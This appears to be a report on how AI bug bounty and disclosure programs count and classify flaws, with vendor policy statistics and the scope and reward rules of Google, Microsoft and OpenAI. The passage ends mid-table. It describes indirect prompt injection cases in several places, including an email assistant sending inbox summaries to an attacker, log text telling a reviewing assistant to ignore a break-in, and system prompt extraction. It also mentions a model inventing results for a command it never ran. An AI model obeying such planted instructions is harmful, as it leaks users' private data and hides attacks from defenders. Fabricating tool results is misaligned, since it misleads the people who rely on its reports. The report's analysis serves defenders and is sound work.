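# What AI bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure data show about weaknesses in AI products

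## How a bug report becomes a statistic

A bug bounty program pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws that meet its published rules. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened such programs for AI products in recent years. In this report, AI products are chatbots, coding assistants and other software built around a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Some companies publish figures on the reports they receive, and journalists, security vendors and people who compile risk lists use those figures as a guide to where AI products are weak. How reliable a guide they are depends on how a flaw in a product comes to be counted.

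A vulnerability disclosure program, unlike a bug bounty, accepts reports of flaws without paying for them. Some companies offer only an email address and a few lines of text. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sorts the policies of 264 AI vendors by type of reporting channel and finds that 96 vendors had none. The products of those 96 vendors may have many flaws that no vendor program counts.

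### From the rules to the fix

A company starts by publishing its rules. These set the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw the program accepts reports about, and in a paying program they usually list maximum rewards. For AI products, the scope depends on a few terms that outsiders tend to confuse. In direct prompt injection, the user's own text makes a model disregard its instructions, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to depart from its script. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a page, email or file, and that text steers a model someone else is using. For example, a stranger might send an email containing an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to a person whose assistant summarizes their inbox. If the assistant obeys, the result is data exfiltration, which means private data is moved to a place the attacker can read. A jailbreak is input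 that makes a model produce content its safety rules forbid, and often only the person who asked for the content sees it.

The rules depend heavily on whether there is a victim. In guidance from 2023, Google accepted prompt injections that are invisible to a victim and change the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. For injections, Microsoft (2023) counted inserting a command that makes the model perform a completely different task as a vulnerability, but not inserting irrelevant information into the model's input. Researchers and companies still disagree about what should count.

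After reading the rules, researchers choose a product and test it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's records by a mostly Google team, reports that the company paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. It suggests that a minority are professionals who treat bounties as a major source of income, and that most participants either find a flaw while using a product for another reason or look for flaws as a hobby.

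A researcher who finds a possible vulnerability writes a report with the steps to reproduce it, evidence, and an account of the harm it could do. The report may go straight to the company, as with Google and Microsoft, or through a platform. The best-known platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, host programs for many companies, each with its own scope. Bugcrowd's clients include OpenAI. A third platform, huntr, specializes in open-source projects. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that huntr passes reports on to the people who maintain the code.

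The report then goes through triage, which determines whether it is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is. On many HackerOne programs, the platform's staff do this first. *The View from the Other Side*, a post by a HackerOne analyst, describes how the team removes duplicates and reports that need no action before the company sees the rest. The company may then repeat the work. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, verify the platform's check, decide for themselves whether a report is in scope and new, then score its severity and open an internal ticket.

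Reports that fail triage receive different labels, which determine what enters a count. In HackerOne's *Report States*, a "not applicable" report contains no reproducible issue, and the reporter loses reputation points for it. The penalty for spam is larger. A "duplicate" describes something the company already knew about. An "informative" report is valid but calls for no action, and programs often use this label for flaws that are out of scope or risks they have accepted. A real weakness can therefore be labeled informative, and a tally of resolved flaws will leave it out.

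Severity depends on what an attacker could achieve. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops to important. The same technique used on the same model can therefore receive different severity ratings in different products.

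The decision to pay for a report is separate from the decision to accept it. At Google, a security engineer who accepts a report files a bug with the product team. A panel then votes on the reward, usually within two or three weeks, while the product team works on a fix. The panel can still decide that the issue is out of scope, a duplicate, or intended behavior. The reward table lists only maximum amounts, and reviewers adjust the reward based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is.

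Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) notes that on HackerOne the program decides whether to make a report public. For software that customers install themselves, the company or project normally issues a security advisory, a public notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The advisory often carries a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. Several hundred authorized bodies assign these identifiers, and many of them supply the vulnerable products themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the body with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign one. That body may not refuse merely because the product is an AI or cloud product. The rules also recommend disclosure where a flaw could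 cause significant harm or where outsiders need to act on it. When a chatbot runs on the company's own servers, the company can fix it without anyone else having to act, so publication is largely its own choice unless the potential harm was significant.

A CVE record should also name a CWE, an entry in a public catalog of weakness types such as command injection. Entry 1427, which GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces, now covers prompt injection and attributes it to applications that give a model trusted and untrusted instructions without distinguishing between them. The CWE catalog is a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts vulnerabilities into classes. Some taxonomies also rank their classes by importance. The most cited in the field is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risk categories for software built on language models that the OWASP community of security practitioners maintains.

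### What "vulnerabilities found" can mean

Companies and reporters use the phrase for at least five quantities, and the gaps between them are large.

The number of reports received is the largest figure and the least informative. Reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, but the company found that most were false positives or low-quality AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source software. Google said that it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and that the vast majority were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

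A valid report is one that triage has confirmed, though programs differ on whether it must also be new or earn a payment. If ten people independently report the same flaw, all ten reports may be correct, but a count of unique flaws merges them into one. Sometimes a single report must also be split into several flaws. At Google, one report can lead to several product bugs, though most lead to none. Wang and colleagues therefore used a de-duplicated list of bugs rather than the reports.

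Fewer reports are paid than confirmed, because a company may confirm a flaw but judge it too minor for a reward, and vulnerability disclosure programs don't pay for reports at all.

Published advisories and CVEs are the last stage, and even they don't count flaws consistently. Christey and Martin (2013), who maintained two large vulnerability databases, observed in *Buying Into the Bias* that one database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten. The current CVE rules assign an identifier to each flaw that developers can fix independently, and recommend a single identifier when the assigner is unsure. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, so a flaw in a popular library counts once no matter how many AI applications contain it. OSVDB (2013), the blog of one of those databases, called treating CVE identifiers as a count of vulnerabilities technically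 inaccurate.

Labels also introduce errors. Kaur examined the 200 most upvoted public HackerOne reports from 2021 to early 2026 that carried either of two access-control tags, looking for cases where a server checks who the user is but not whether the requested record belongs to that user. With this flaw, a user can open a colleague's invoice by changing the invoice number in a web address. After an initial filter, 107 reports remained for full classification, and 23 of those (21.5%) did not fit that description, so counting tags alone would have overstated the number of such flaws. The sample is small and Kaur relied partly on a language model to sort it, but an overcount is plausible because researchers and programs choose tags more for convenience than for later statistics.

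### A model of the selection

Christey and Martin set out the path from a researcher's choice of target to a database entry and listed the biases that creep in along it. One can put much of their argument into a single line of arithmetic. For any class of weakness,

published count = weaknesses that exist × share searched for × chance of being found × share accepted × share published.

Each term applies to what remains after the one before it. The share searched for is the fraction of existing weaknesses that lie where someone is looking for that kind of flaw. The chance of being found is the probability that the search succeeds and leads to a report. The share accepted is the fraction of reports that pass triage, and the share published is the fraction of accepted reports that become public. The formula counts distinct, correctly labeled flaws, so anyone applying it must first remove the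 duplicates and mislabeled reports described above. The result is an average, and real counts vary around it.

In an invented example of this effect, two classes of weakness, A and B, have 100 instances each.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that exist | 100 | 100 |
| Share searched for | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being found | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share accepted | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Share published | 0.5 | 0.5 |
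| Published cases | 9 | 1 |

Researchers look for 50 of the 100 A weaknesses and 20 of the 100 B weaknesses, and they find 20 and 8. Triagers accept 18 of the A reports and 2 of the B reports, and half of each group is published, which leaves nine public cases of A and one of B. The whole ninefold gap comes from differences in search (a factor of 2.5) and acceptance (a factor of 3.6), but a reader who sees only the published cases will naturally take A for the bigger problem. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because some weaknesses are more likely than others to be sought, accepted or published.

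Evidence from real programs suggests that the shares do vary this much, partly because researchers look for flaws where the rewards are higher. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for ordinary security flaws from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its lowest-priority products unchanged. Over the next six months researchers found on average three more flaws a month in the most sensitive tier of products than before, and the mix shifted away from Google's everyday applications. Someone who saw only the counts might have concluded that the most sensitive products had become less secure. Wang and colleagues warn that outside events could explain part of the change, though they saw no comparable rise in two Google programs whose rewards did not change.

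A single person can also change a count. Christey and Martin recall that in August 2008, one researcher using a crude but effective method caused a marked spike in reports of symlink flaws, which involve files that point to other files. Those flaws were already in the software the month before.

Whether a report is accepted depends partly on the class of weakness, because vendors' rules cover some classes more often than others. Piao and colleagues found that when AI vendors' rules address whether a class is in scope, they include prompt injection 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. Acceptance can also depend on who submits the report. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical HackerOne reports with different outcomes and found that in borderline cases the researcher with the higher reputation tended to fare better.

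Of the 9,942 public HackerOne reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, 8,542 (86%) were valid. Most reports to Google produce no bug, so public reports are unlikely to be representative of submissions in general.

A low share accepted also lowers the share searched for, because professionals have little reason to look for a class of flaw they know the company rejects. Rejecting a class therefore reduces its count in two ways. This is why both shares are low for Class B in the example. A program that accepts no reports of a class will publish a count of zero for it, however many such weaknesses the product contains.

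Dividing one class's formula by the other's shows that the ratio of published counts equals the ratio of weaknesses only when the product of the four shares is the same for both classes. The individual shares can differ, since a class that few people search for but companies readily accept could end up with the same product, but this isn't safe to assume. If the products differ, a limit on the distortion would still help. If someone could show that selection favors A over B by at most nine to one, a published ratio of 45 to 1 would imply at least five times as many A weaknesses as B weaknesses. Comparing one class with itself over time is safer, provided that rewards, rules and search tools have not changed. Small counts need extra care in all these cases because, if each B weakness in the example has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being published, the published count will be zero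 more than a third of the time.

Outsiders can rarely see how much people searched for bugs or how often those searches failed. The share of reports that companies accept is easier to estimate, because companies publish their rules for accepting them.

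## Which AI failures count as vulnerabilities

Those rules depend on when a language model's misbehavior amounts to a vulnerability, a question security specialists have not settled. Piao and colleagues describe two positions. One is that a flaw counts because of the security property it breaks, whatever technique the attacker used. The other is that models fail in ways that ordinary software does not, so companies need different rules for them. A company's choice between these positions affects which reports it counts, and sometimes how many flaws it sees in the same set of reports.

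### The outcome view

CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, treats a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021). A security policy concerns who may read, change or use something, so an attack can violate it regardless of the method used. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs them. If those commands expose customer records, and a prompt gets a chatbot to reveal the same records, the breach is the same. The prompt flaw is therefore a vulnerability too, and a program that pays for reports of data leaks already covers it. Under this definition, a model failure that violates no security policy is not a vulnerability,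 even if it is embarrassing.

The CWE catalog fits this view because it classifies prompt injection as a subtype of command injection, as GCVE's copy of the entry shows. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) also does not treat flaws in deep learning models, which include today's chatbots, as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, although it lists ways in which AI and software flaws differ.

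In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the bug bounty hunter Thacker (2025) extends the argument with the example of an email assistant that summarizes an inbox containing an attacker's instructions. In one version, the assistant writes the summary into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the user's browser sends it there by trying to load the image. In another, the assistant emails the summary to the attacker. In a third, it fetches a web page whose address contains the summary. The injection is much the same each time, but the developer can fix the first by blocking images from unknown sites, the second by requiring the user's approval before sending email, and the third by letting the assistant fetch only addresses the user has supplied.

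Thacker estimates that about 95% of the time the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do, and the injection only delivers the attack. This is his impression, and he offers no data for it. More important for statistics, he reports that some program managers close reports of such vulnerabilities as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". A program would record one flaw in the email assistant if it sorted by cause, but three if it sorted by fix. The CVE rule that gives each independently fixable flaw its own identifier supports counting three.

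One weakness of the outcome view is that it depends heavily on what counts as an "implicit security policy". If a company forbids its chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, a jailbreak that gets the explanation violates a policy, but people disagree about whether it is a *security* policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" in nearly the same words CERT/CC uses for a vulnerability, but it includes policies on safety and other undesirable effects, so many more failures count. Violations may also be hard to judge because, as *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out, the specified behavior of an AI feature may amount to responding helpfully, and an unhelpful response is not necessarily a bug.

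Another objection is that causes matter too. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to Thacker, Miessler (2025) notes that the CWE catalog lists SQL injection as a weakness because the database cannot tell the structure of a query from the user's data. A model confuses instructions and data in a similar way. If developers close the three exits in the email assistant, an attacker can still mislead the model just as easily and may find a fourth exit. Thacker concedes that some products have no exit to close. For example, an attacker could write text into security logs telling the assistant that reviews them to ignore a break-in. Reliably catching the omission would require a person to check every alert, which would defeat the assistant's purpose.

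### The separate-kind view

One argument for treating model failures separately is that a model applies statistical rules learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows explicit instructions written by programmers. A model may therefore fail on one run and work correctly on the next, and there may be no faulty line of code to fix. Disclosure procedures were designed for flaws that a researcher can reproduce step by step and a company can patch. If many model failures can be neither reproduced that way nor patched, those procedures will handle them badly.

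In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why prompt injection has no clean patch. A developer can stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, which prevent the database from reading user input as an instruction. A model, however, receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no built-in division between instructions and data for a developer to enforce. Developers can train a model to favor their instructions and can mark text that came from outside, but these measures only lower an attacker's chances. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate the problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP was still calling it unresolved in June 2026.

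People who accept these premises recommend different ways of handling AI failures. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because, it said, they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly, and it sent reporters to a separate form, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a parallel disclosure process for model flaws. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) compares prompt injection to malware, an inherent risk of any general-purpose operating system, and argues that disclosures should concern an AI agent's architecture, not individual prompts that happened to work.

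CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require a patch, though much of the case against counting AI failures as vulnerabilities concerns patches. The definition also expressly allows for vulnerabilities that come from design decisions. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm, and expects machine learning to need both, as every other sector does. David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability even though he thinks it may never go away. Conventional software can be unpredictable too, since some bugs appear only when two operations happen to overlap in time.

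The separate-kind view can also obscure the difference between a model and the product around it. Each version of Thacker's attack has a probabilistic trigger but an ordinary, deterministic fix. David C's own advice is to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, such as reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Minutes of the CVE Board, which describe a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive CVE identifiers, similarly record that most issues arise in applications and not in the models themselves. The two views therefore differ little on injections that lead to theft, because the theft breaks a security policy and the developer can usually block the route, but they diverge on failures that stay inside the conversation.

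### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied how companies' policies handle these questions. They took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and grouped the products by company, which gave them their 264 vendors. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, where websites post contact details for security reports, and on bug bounty platforms, search engines and the vendor's own site. They collected 168 policies, searched them for AI terms and read the results. They found that 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mention AI-related vulnerabilities. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by theme. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). One of them then labeled the rest.

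In the sample, 96 vendors (36%) have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% run a bug bounty program, 16% run a vulnerability disclosure program, and the remaining 21 vendors offer only a contact address or similar channel. Companies that develop their own models have done the most. Of these, 48% mention AI vulnerabilities and only 8% have no channel, while 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms have none.

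The researchers counted how often policies put each class of weakness in or out of scope. The shares below are based on those counts.

| Class of weakness | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% | 70–100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | 10–57% |
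| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 3–51% |

These numbers are so small that if two of the six vendors that exclude hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) started accepting them, the share in scope would triple. The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions in small samples. It assumes the vendors are a random draw from a larger group, which they are not, so the ranges only illustrate how little seven or fourteen policies can establish. Most of the 264 vendors are not in the table because their policies don't mention these classes.

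Piao and colleagues see support for the outcome view here. Vendors nearly always accept a class when its name describes a violated security goal, such as system integrity or access to data (29 of 32 mentions), but are less consistent when the name describes an attack. The difference is partly a matter of wording. "Access to another customer's data" states the harm, while "prompt injection" could refer to anything from stolen email to offensive text. A vendor that excludes prompt injection might well pay for the same attack if the report called it unauthorized data access.

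Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, doesn't fit either view well. It exploits what the model has learned and has no obvious single patch, yet nine of ten policies accept it. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors take it seriously because it threatens their own intellectual property. Who bears the loss may predict acceptance better than how the attack works, but with so few policies this is only a guess.

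Of the 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 use the same reward scale as for other flaws. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four pay less.

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors). These vendors clarify how to report AI issues. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively invite such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, steer AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
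- **Silent** (115 vendors). Their policies do not address AI vulnerabilities.
- **Restrictive** (103 vendors). Seven refuse AI reports or exclude AI products, and the other 96 are the vendors with no channel for any report.

The last label is harsher than the evidence supports, since a young company with no security contact has not rejected AI reports in particular. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI hasn't necessarily refused such reports either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has no AI rules in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The counts don't quite add up, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse make 53, five more than the 48 that mention AI. The sample also favors established products, and the researchers could not see the rules of ten private programs.

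OpenAI's place among the eight is already out of date. In March 2026 it opened a second paid program, for safety and abuse risks that don't have to meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Such changes are common. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, and more than 57% concerned scope or eligibility. Counts of accepted AI reports from different years may therefore not be comparable.

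### Why vendors refuse reports

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI issues. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited expected behavior, five cited poor reproducibility, and two said they could not patch the problem. Four more considered the risk low. GitHub, for instance, accepts some risk in return for usability, a judgment about severity that doesn't depend on either view.

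The requirement that a bug have an impact is the easiest to defend. The project management company Asana excludes bugs with no measurable security impact. Miessler and Thacker agree on this point more than the titles of their posts suggest. Thacker tells researchers to report what an injection achieved, such as sending email without authorization. Miessler accepts that a bounty program should ask for a specific attack and its effect, because the program exists to fix acute problems. But he wants a company's own security engineers to consider the total risk. A company can therefore reasonably decline to pay for an injection that it should still record as a weakness.

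Excluding an issue because it is expected behavior is more open to dispute. Skyscanner, a travel search company, regards some issues as acceptable for a language model. Miessler counters that the Pope's need to walk among thousands of people is a vulnerability even if his office requires it. People who call it one may think of using a body double. By the same reasoning, engineers who dismiss a model's confusion of instructions and data as inherent may stop looking for better designs.

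A company may also call a behavior "expected" because it relies on another safeguard. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a 2025 report about a coding assistant that could take instructions from the name of a file. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should mitigate it. That may be fair to users who answer carefully, but not everyone will.

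Meta excludes issues that researchers cannot consistently reproduce. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes a looser standard for professional testers' reports, which could also apply to bug bounty reports. The tester would state the model version, prompt, tools and other conditions, and could then show that the attack succeeds with some probability instead of every time.

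OpenAI objected that some problems have no direct fix. Google similarly said in October 2025 that a reward program was not the right format for content issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Both companies still wanted to hear about such problems through other channels. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, criticized OpenAI's original program for forbidding researchers to publish what they submitted. She told TechTarget that problems a company chooses not to fix may still be dangerous and that the public should know about them. Customers arguably need this information more when no patch is coming, because they can then only decide whether to use the product for a given task.

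Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the systems' scope was often unclear even after a careful reading of the documentation. They would avoid most of these disputes by accepting reports of every kind of flaw. Their system uses a few early questions to classify each flaw, then sends the report to the organizations that may need it. This would keep a record of failures that are otherwise excluded. Companies would still have to decide which flaws to pay for, and someone would have to check the additional reports.

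### Four hard cases

A user who talks a chatbot into writing malware in a private session has not affected anyone else's account, so on the outcome view there is nothing to report. Google excludes jailbreaks partly for this reason and partly because they are difficult to prevent completely. But the malware may later harm people who have never used the chatbot, and if the company's rule against writing malware counts as a security policy, the jailbreak is reportable even on the outcome view. On the separate-kind view, the jailbreak is a real failure that belongs in its own channel. OpenAI comes close to this view, since it excludes jailbreaks from its public programs but invites selected researchers to look for some dangerous kinds. The disagreement is largely about whether a company is responsible for what customers do with a model's output, and neither definition of a vulnerability covers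 that question.

Hallucinations cause less disagreement. A chatbot that invents a court case usually does so without an attacker, and no one gains access to anything. Amazon considers such problems a matter of responsible use with no clear effect on application security. Hallucinations fit the separate-kind view's description of a statistical failure without a patch, but even its supporters have little reason to call them security vulnerabilities. The broader term "flaw" in *FLARE-AI* can include them. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* explicitly excludes one kind of hallucination that causes trouble in triage. A researcher tells the assistant to run a command, and the model makes up a convincing result, but no computer runs the command. If a triager accepted the transcript as proof, the company would record a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist.

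The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user's conversation begins. Leaking it breaches confidentiality only if the developer meant the text to be secret. Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Google (2023) counted an extraction only when the prompt contained sensitive information. TecnetOne, a security company, describes four issues that an engineer, John Russell, reported in Microsoft's Copilot, including injections that exposed its system prompt. Microsoft answered that he had crossed no security boundary and that the effects were confined to his own session. Russell countered that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs, so the fault could not be a limitation of all language models. His comparison suggests that the problem can be prevented, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. According to TecnetOne,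 OWASP holds that a leak matters when the prompt contains sensitive data or when the product relies on the prompt to enforce security rules. This applies the outcome view to system prompts and attributes the mistake to the developer who stored a secret where the model could repeat it.

As a final case, suppose that an injection hidden in an email makes an assistant send a private file to the attacker in 20% of attempts. On the outcome view, this is plainly a vulnerability. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 users can expect to steal 200 files.

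A triager who tests the same one-in-five attack three times will see no effect 51% of the time (0.8³) and may conclude that the report is false. OpenAI's 2026 rules require an injection of this kind to reproduce at least half the time, so this one would not qualify, however valuable the stolen files were. Chance also affects whether an attack meets the threshold in testing. If a triager made ten attempts and required five successes, the one-in-five attack would pass about 3% of the time, and an attack that truly works half the time would fail about 38% of the time. A threshold gives engineers a standard for testing fixes. But unless the company records the success rates of the reports it rejects, the threshold also removes from the count attacks that usually fail against one person but would succeed many times if used against thousands.

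## Scope and reward rules at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

As of late 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay for reports of indirect prompt injections that steal another person's data. They record these reports under different names and pay different amounts, and each company has changed its rules since 2023. Anyone combining the three companies' figures, or following one company's figures over time, has to know which rules applied when.

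### Google

Google published criteria for AI flaws in October 2023 and grouped them mostly by technique, with prompt attacks as one group. Training data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to repeat text it was trained on, qualified only if the text was sensitive and not public. Model manipulation means planting hidden behavior in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. It qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. An adversarial perturbation, which is an input crafted to make a model misjudge it, had to fool a security control reliably to qualify. Model theft had to involve the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model. Google also rejected reports of people using its AI for something that other tools already allow, such as getting the answer to a harmful question when the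 answer is online.

These criteria belonged to a program for abuse risks, which Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish from security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature that the company wants to keep. For example, a social network may show users which of their contacts have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a large database of people.

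Google set rewards for abuse risks by impact and probability. An attack rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only a public credit. An attack scored lower on probability if it had prerequisites, such as having to guess a victim's ID, or if the victim was likely to notice it.

In October 2025, Google announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Most of its eight categories name what an attack achieves, not how it works. SecurityWeek and Particle.news (*Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*) reported the amounts below, which are the most Google pays for flaws in its flagship products before bonuses.

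| Category | What it covers | Top base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Moving a victim's private data to the attacker | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Helping an attacker trick people into giving up passwords or similar details | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copying a confidential model | $5,000 |
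| Context manipulation | Lastingly changing what an AI product works from, such as the facts it remembers about its user | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Taking data from places that should be closed to the attacker | Lower |
| Unauthorized product usage | Using a product or feature without the right to it | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Making a product unusable for someone else | Lower |

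The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Data theft could count as either sensitive data exfiltration or an access control bypass, presumably depending on how sensitive the data is, and the reward differs by at least a factor of three. A rise in one category may therefore reflect only a change in how the panel judges borderline cases.

Rewards also depend on the product. Google's flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, its office suite. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, the coding agent Jules, and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features fall into a third tier. A rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in the third. A researcher who specializes in data exfiltration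 can therefore earn as much from Jules as from Search, and may prefer whichever is easier to break.

Google can raise its top payment to $30,000 through bonuses for a report's quality and novelty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The novelty bonus gives researchers a reason to look for new kinds of attack instead of more examples of known ones. This is sensible for a company that already knows about the older kinds, but paid reports may underrepresent the most common flaws as a result.

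Google's list of qualifying bugs includes some prompt injections. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes two examples from the list. In one, an indirect injection causes Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. But some coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, reported that all prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend).

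The mistake probably comes from Google's statement about content. TechRadar quotes Google's security managers asking people to report "content-based issues, including jailbreaks and alignment issues" through in-product feedback. That phrase doesn't mention prompt injection. An injection that only makes a chatbot write something strange would presumably also be a content issue, but one that unlocks a door or forwards someone's email can earn a reward. Google's 2023 criteria made much the same distinction.

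Google's program accepts prompt injections but has no category called prompt injection, so a count of its AI reports by category would show none, however many Google had paid for. The count would also group bugs with different causes. For example, a stranger might be able to make an assistant delete a victim's files because of an injected instruction or because a server didn't check who sent the request, and either could count as a rogue action. Finding out how many rogue actions began with an injection would require reading the reports.

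The new categories also mean that counts from before and after October 2025 can't be compared directly. Google used to class an injection that changed a victim's account as a prompt attack, but now classes it as a rogue action. Tampering with training data had its own group in 2023 but would now probably be classed by the harm it caused. A chart that combined both periods would show prompt attacks falling to zero at the end of 2025, even if Google's products had not changed.

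Google's 2023 criteria named injections that changed a victim's account or influenced decisions about a victim. They did not name data theft, such as silently copying someone's mail, which changes nothing in the account. A researcher who found such a flaw had to rely on a general clause that admitted any other flaw meeting the program's standards for a security or abuse issue. The 2025 program names this kind of theft and puts it near the top of the table, so more reports of it since then would not be surprising. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* also says that the new rules gave researchers more clarity, which should itself bring in reports from people who were previously unsure whether a finding would count.

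Rewards for AI flaws are still much smaller than rewards for the worst ordinary flaws. In its general program, Google lists $101,010 for remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on Google's servers, in its two most sensitive groups of applications, and $75,000 in normal applications. The top base reward for a rogue action is about a fifth of $101,010. The gap may be fair because remote code execution is usually worse and harder to achieve, but it gives the most skilled researchers a reason to look for other kinds of flaws instead. A single panel now reviews each report and pays the highest amount available under the abuse and security tables, so a server flaw in an AI feature may be rewarded and counted as an ordinary flaw.

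### Microsoft

Microsoft opened its AI bounty in October 2023 with rewards of up to $15,000, starting with the AI version of its search engine, Bing (Microsoft, 2023). MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* reproduces the original reward table, which listed three types of flaw, all specific to AI. Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, means changing a model's response to a request without changing the model. Model manipulation means changing the model itself. Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out something confidential about its training data, its design or other people's inputs. Microsoft paid only for critical and important flaws.

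Microsoft's program moved from Bing to Copilot, the company's general assistant, in 2024. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft added ordinary types of flaw to the reward table, and on February 6 it began paying for flaws of moderate severity. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reported that the number of types rose from three to 14. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) said the company would now apply both its AI severity scale and the one it uses for all its online services, and called this one of the most impactful changes.

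The table below compares the original 2023 rewards with those of late 2026 for some of the types. The 2023 amounts are for high-quality reports, and the 2026 amounts are for complete reports.

| Type of flaw | Critical, 2023 | Critical, late 2026 | Important, late 2026 | Moderate, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $15,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
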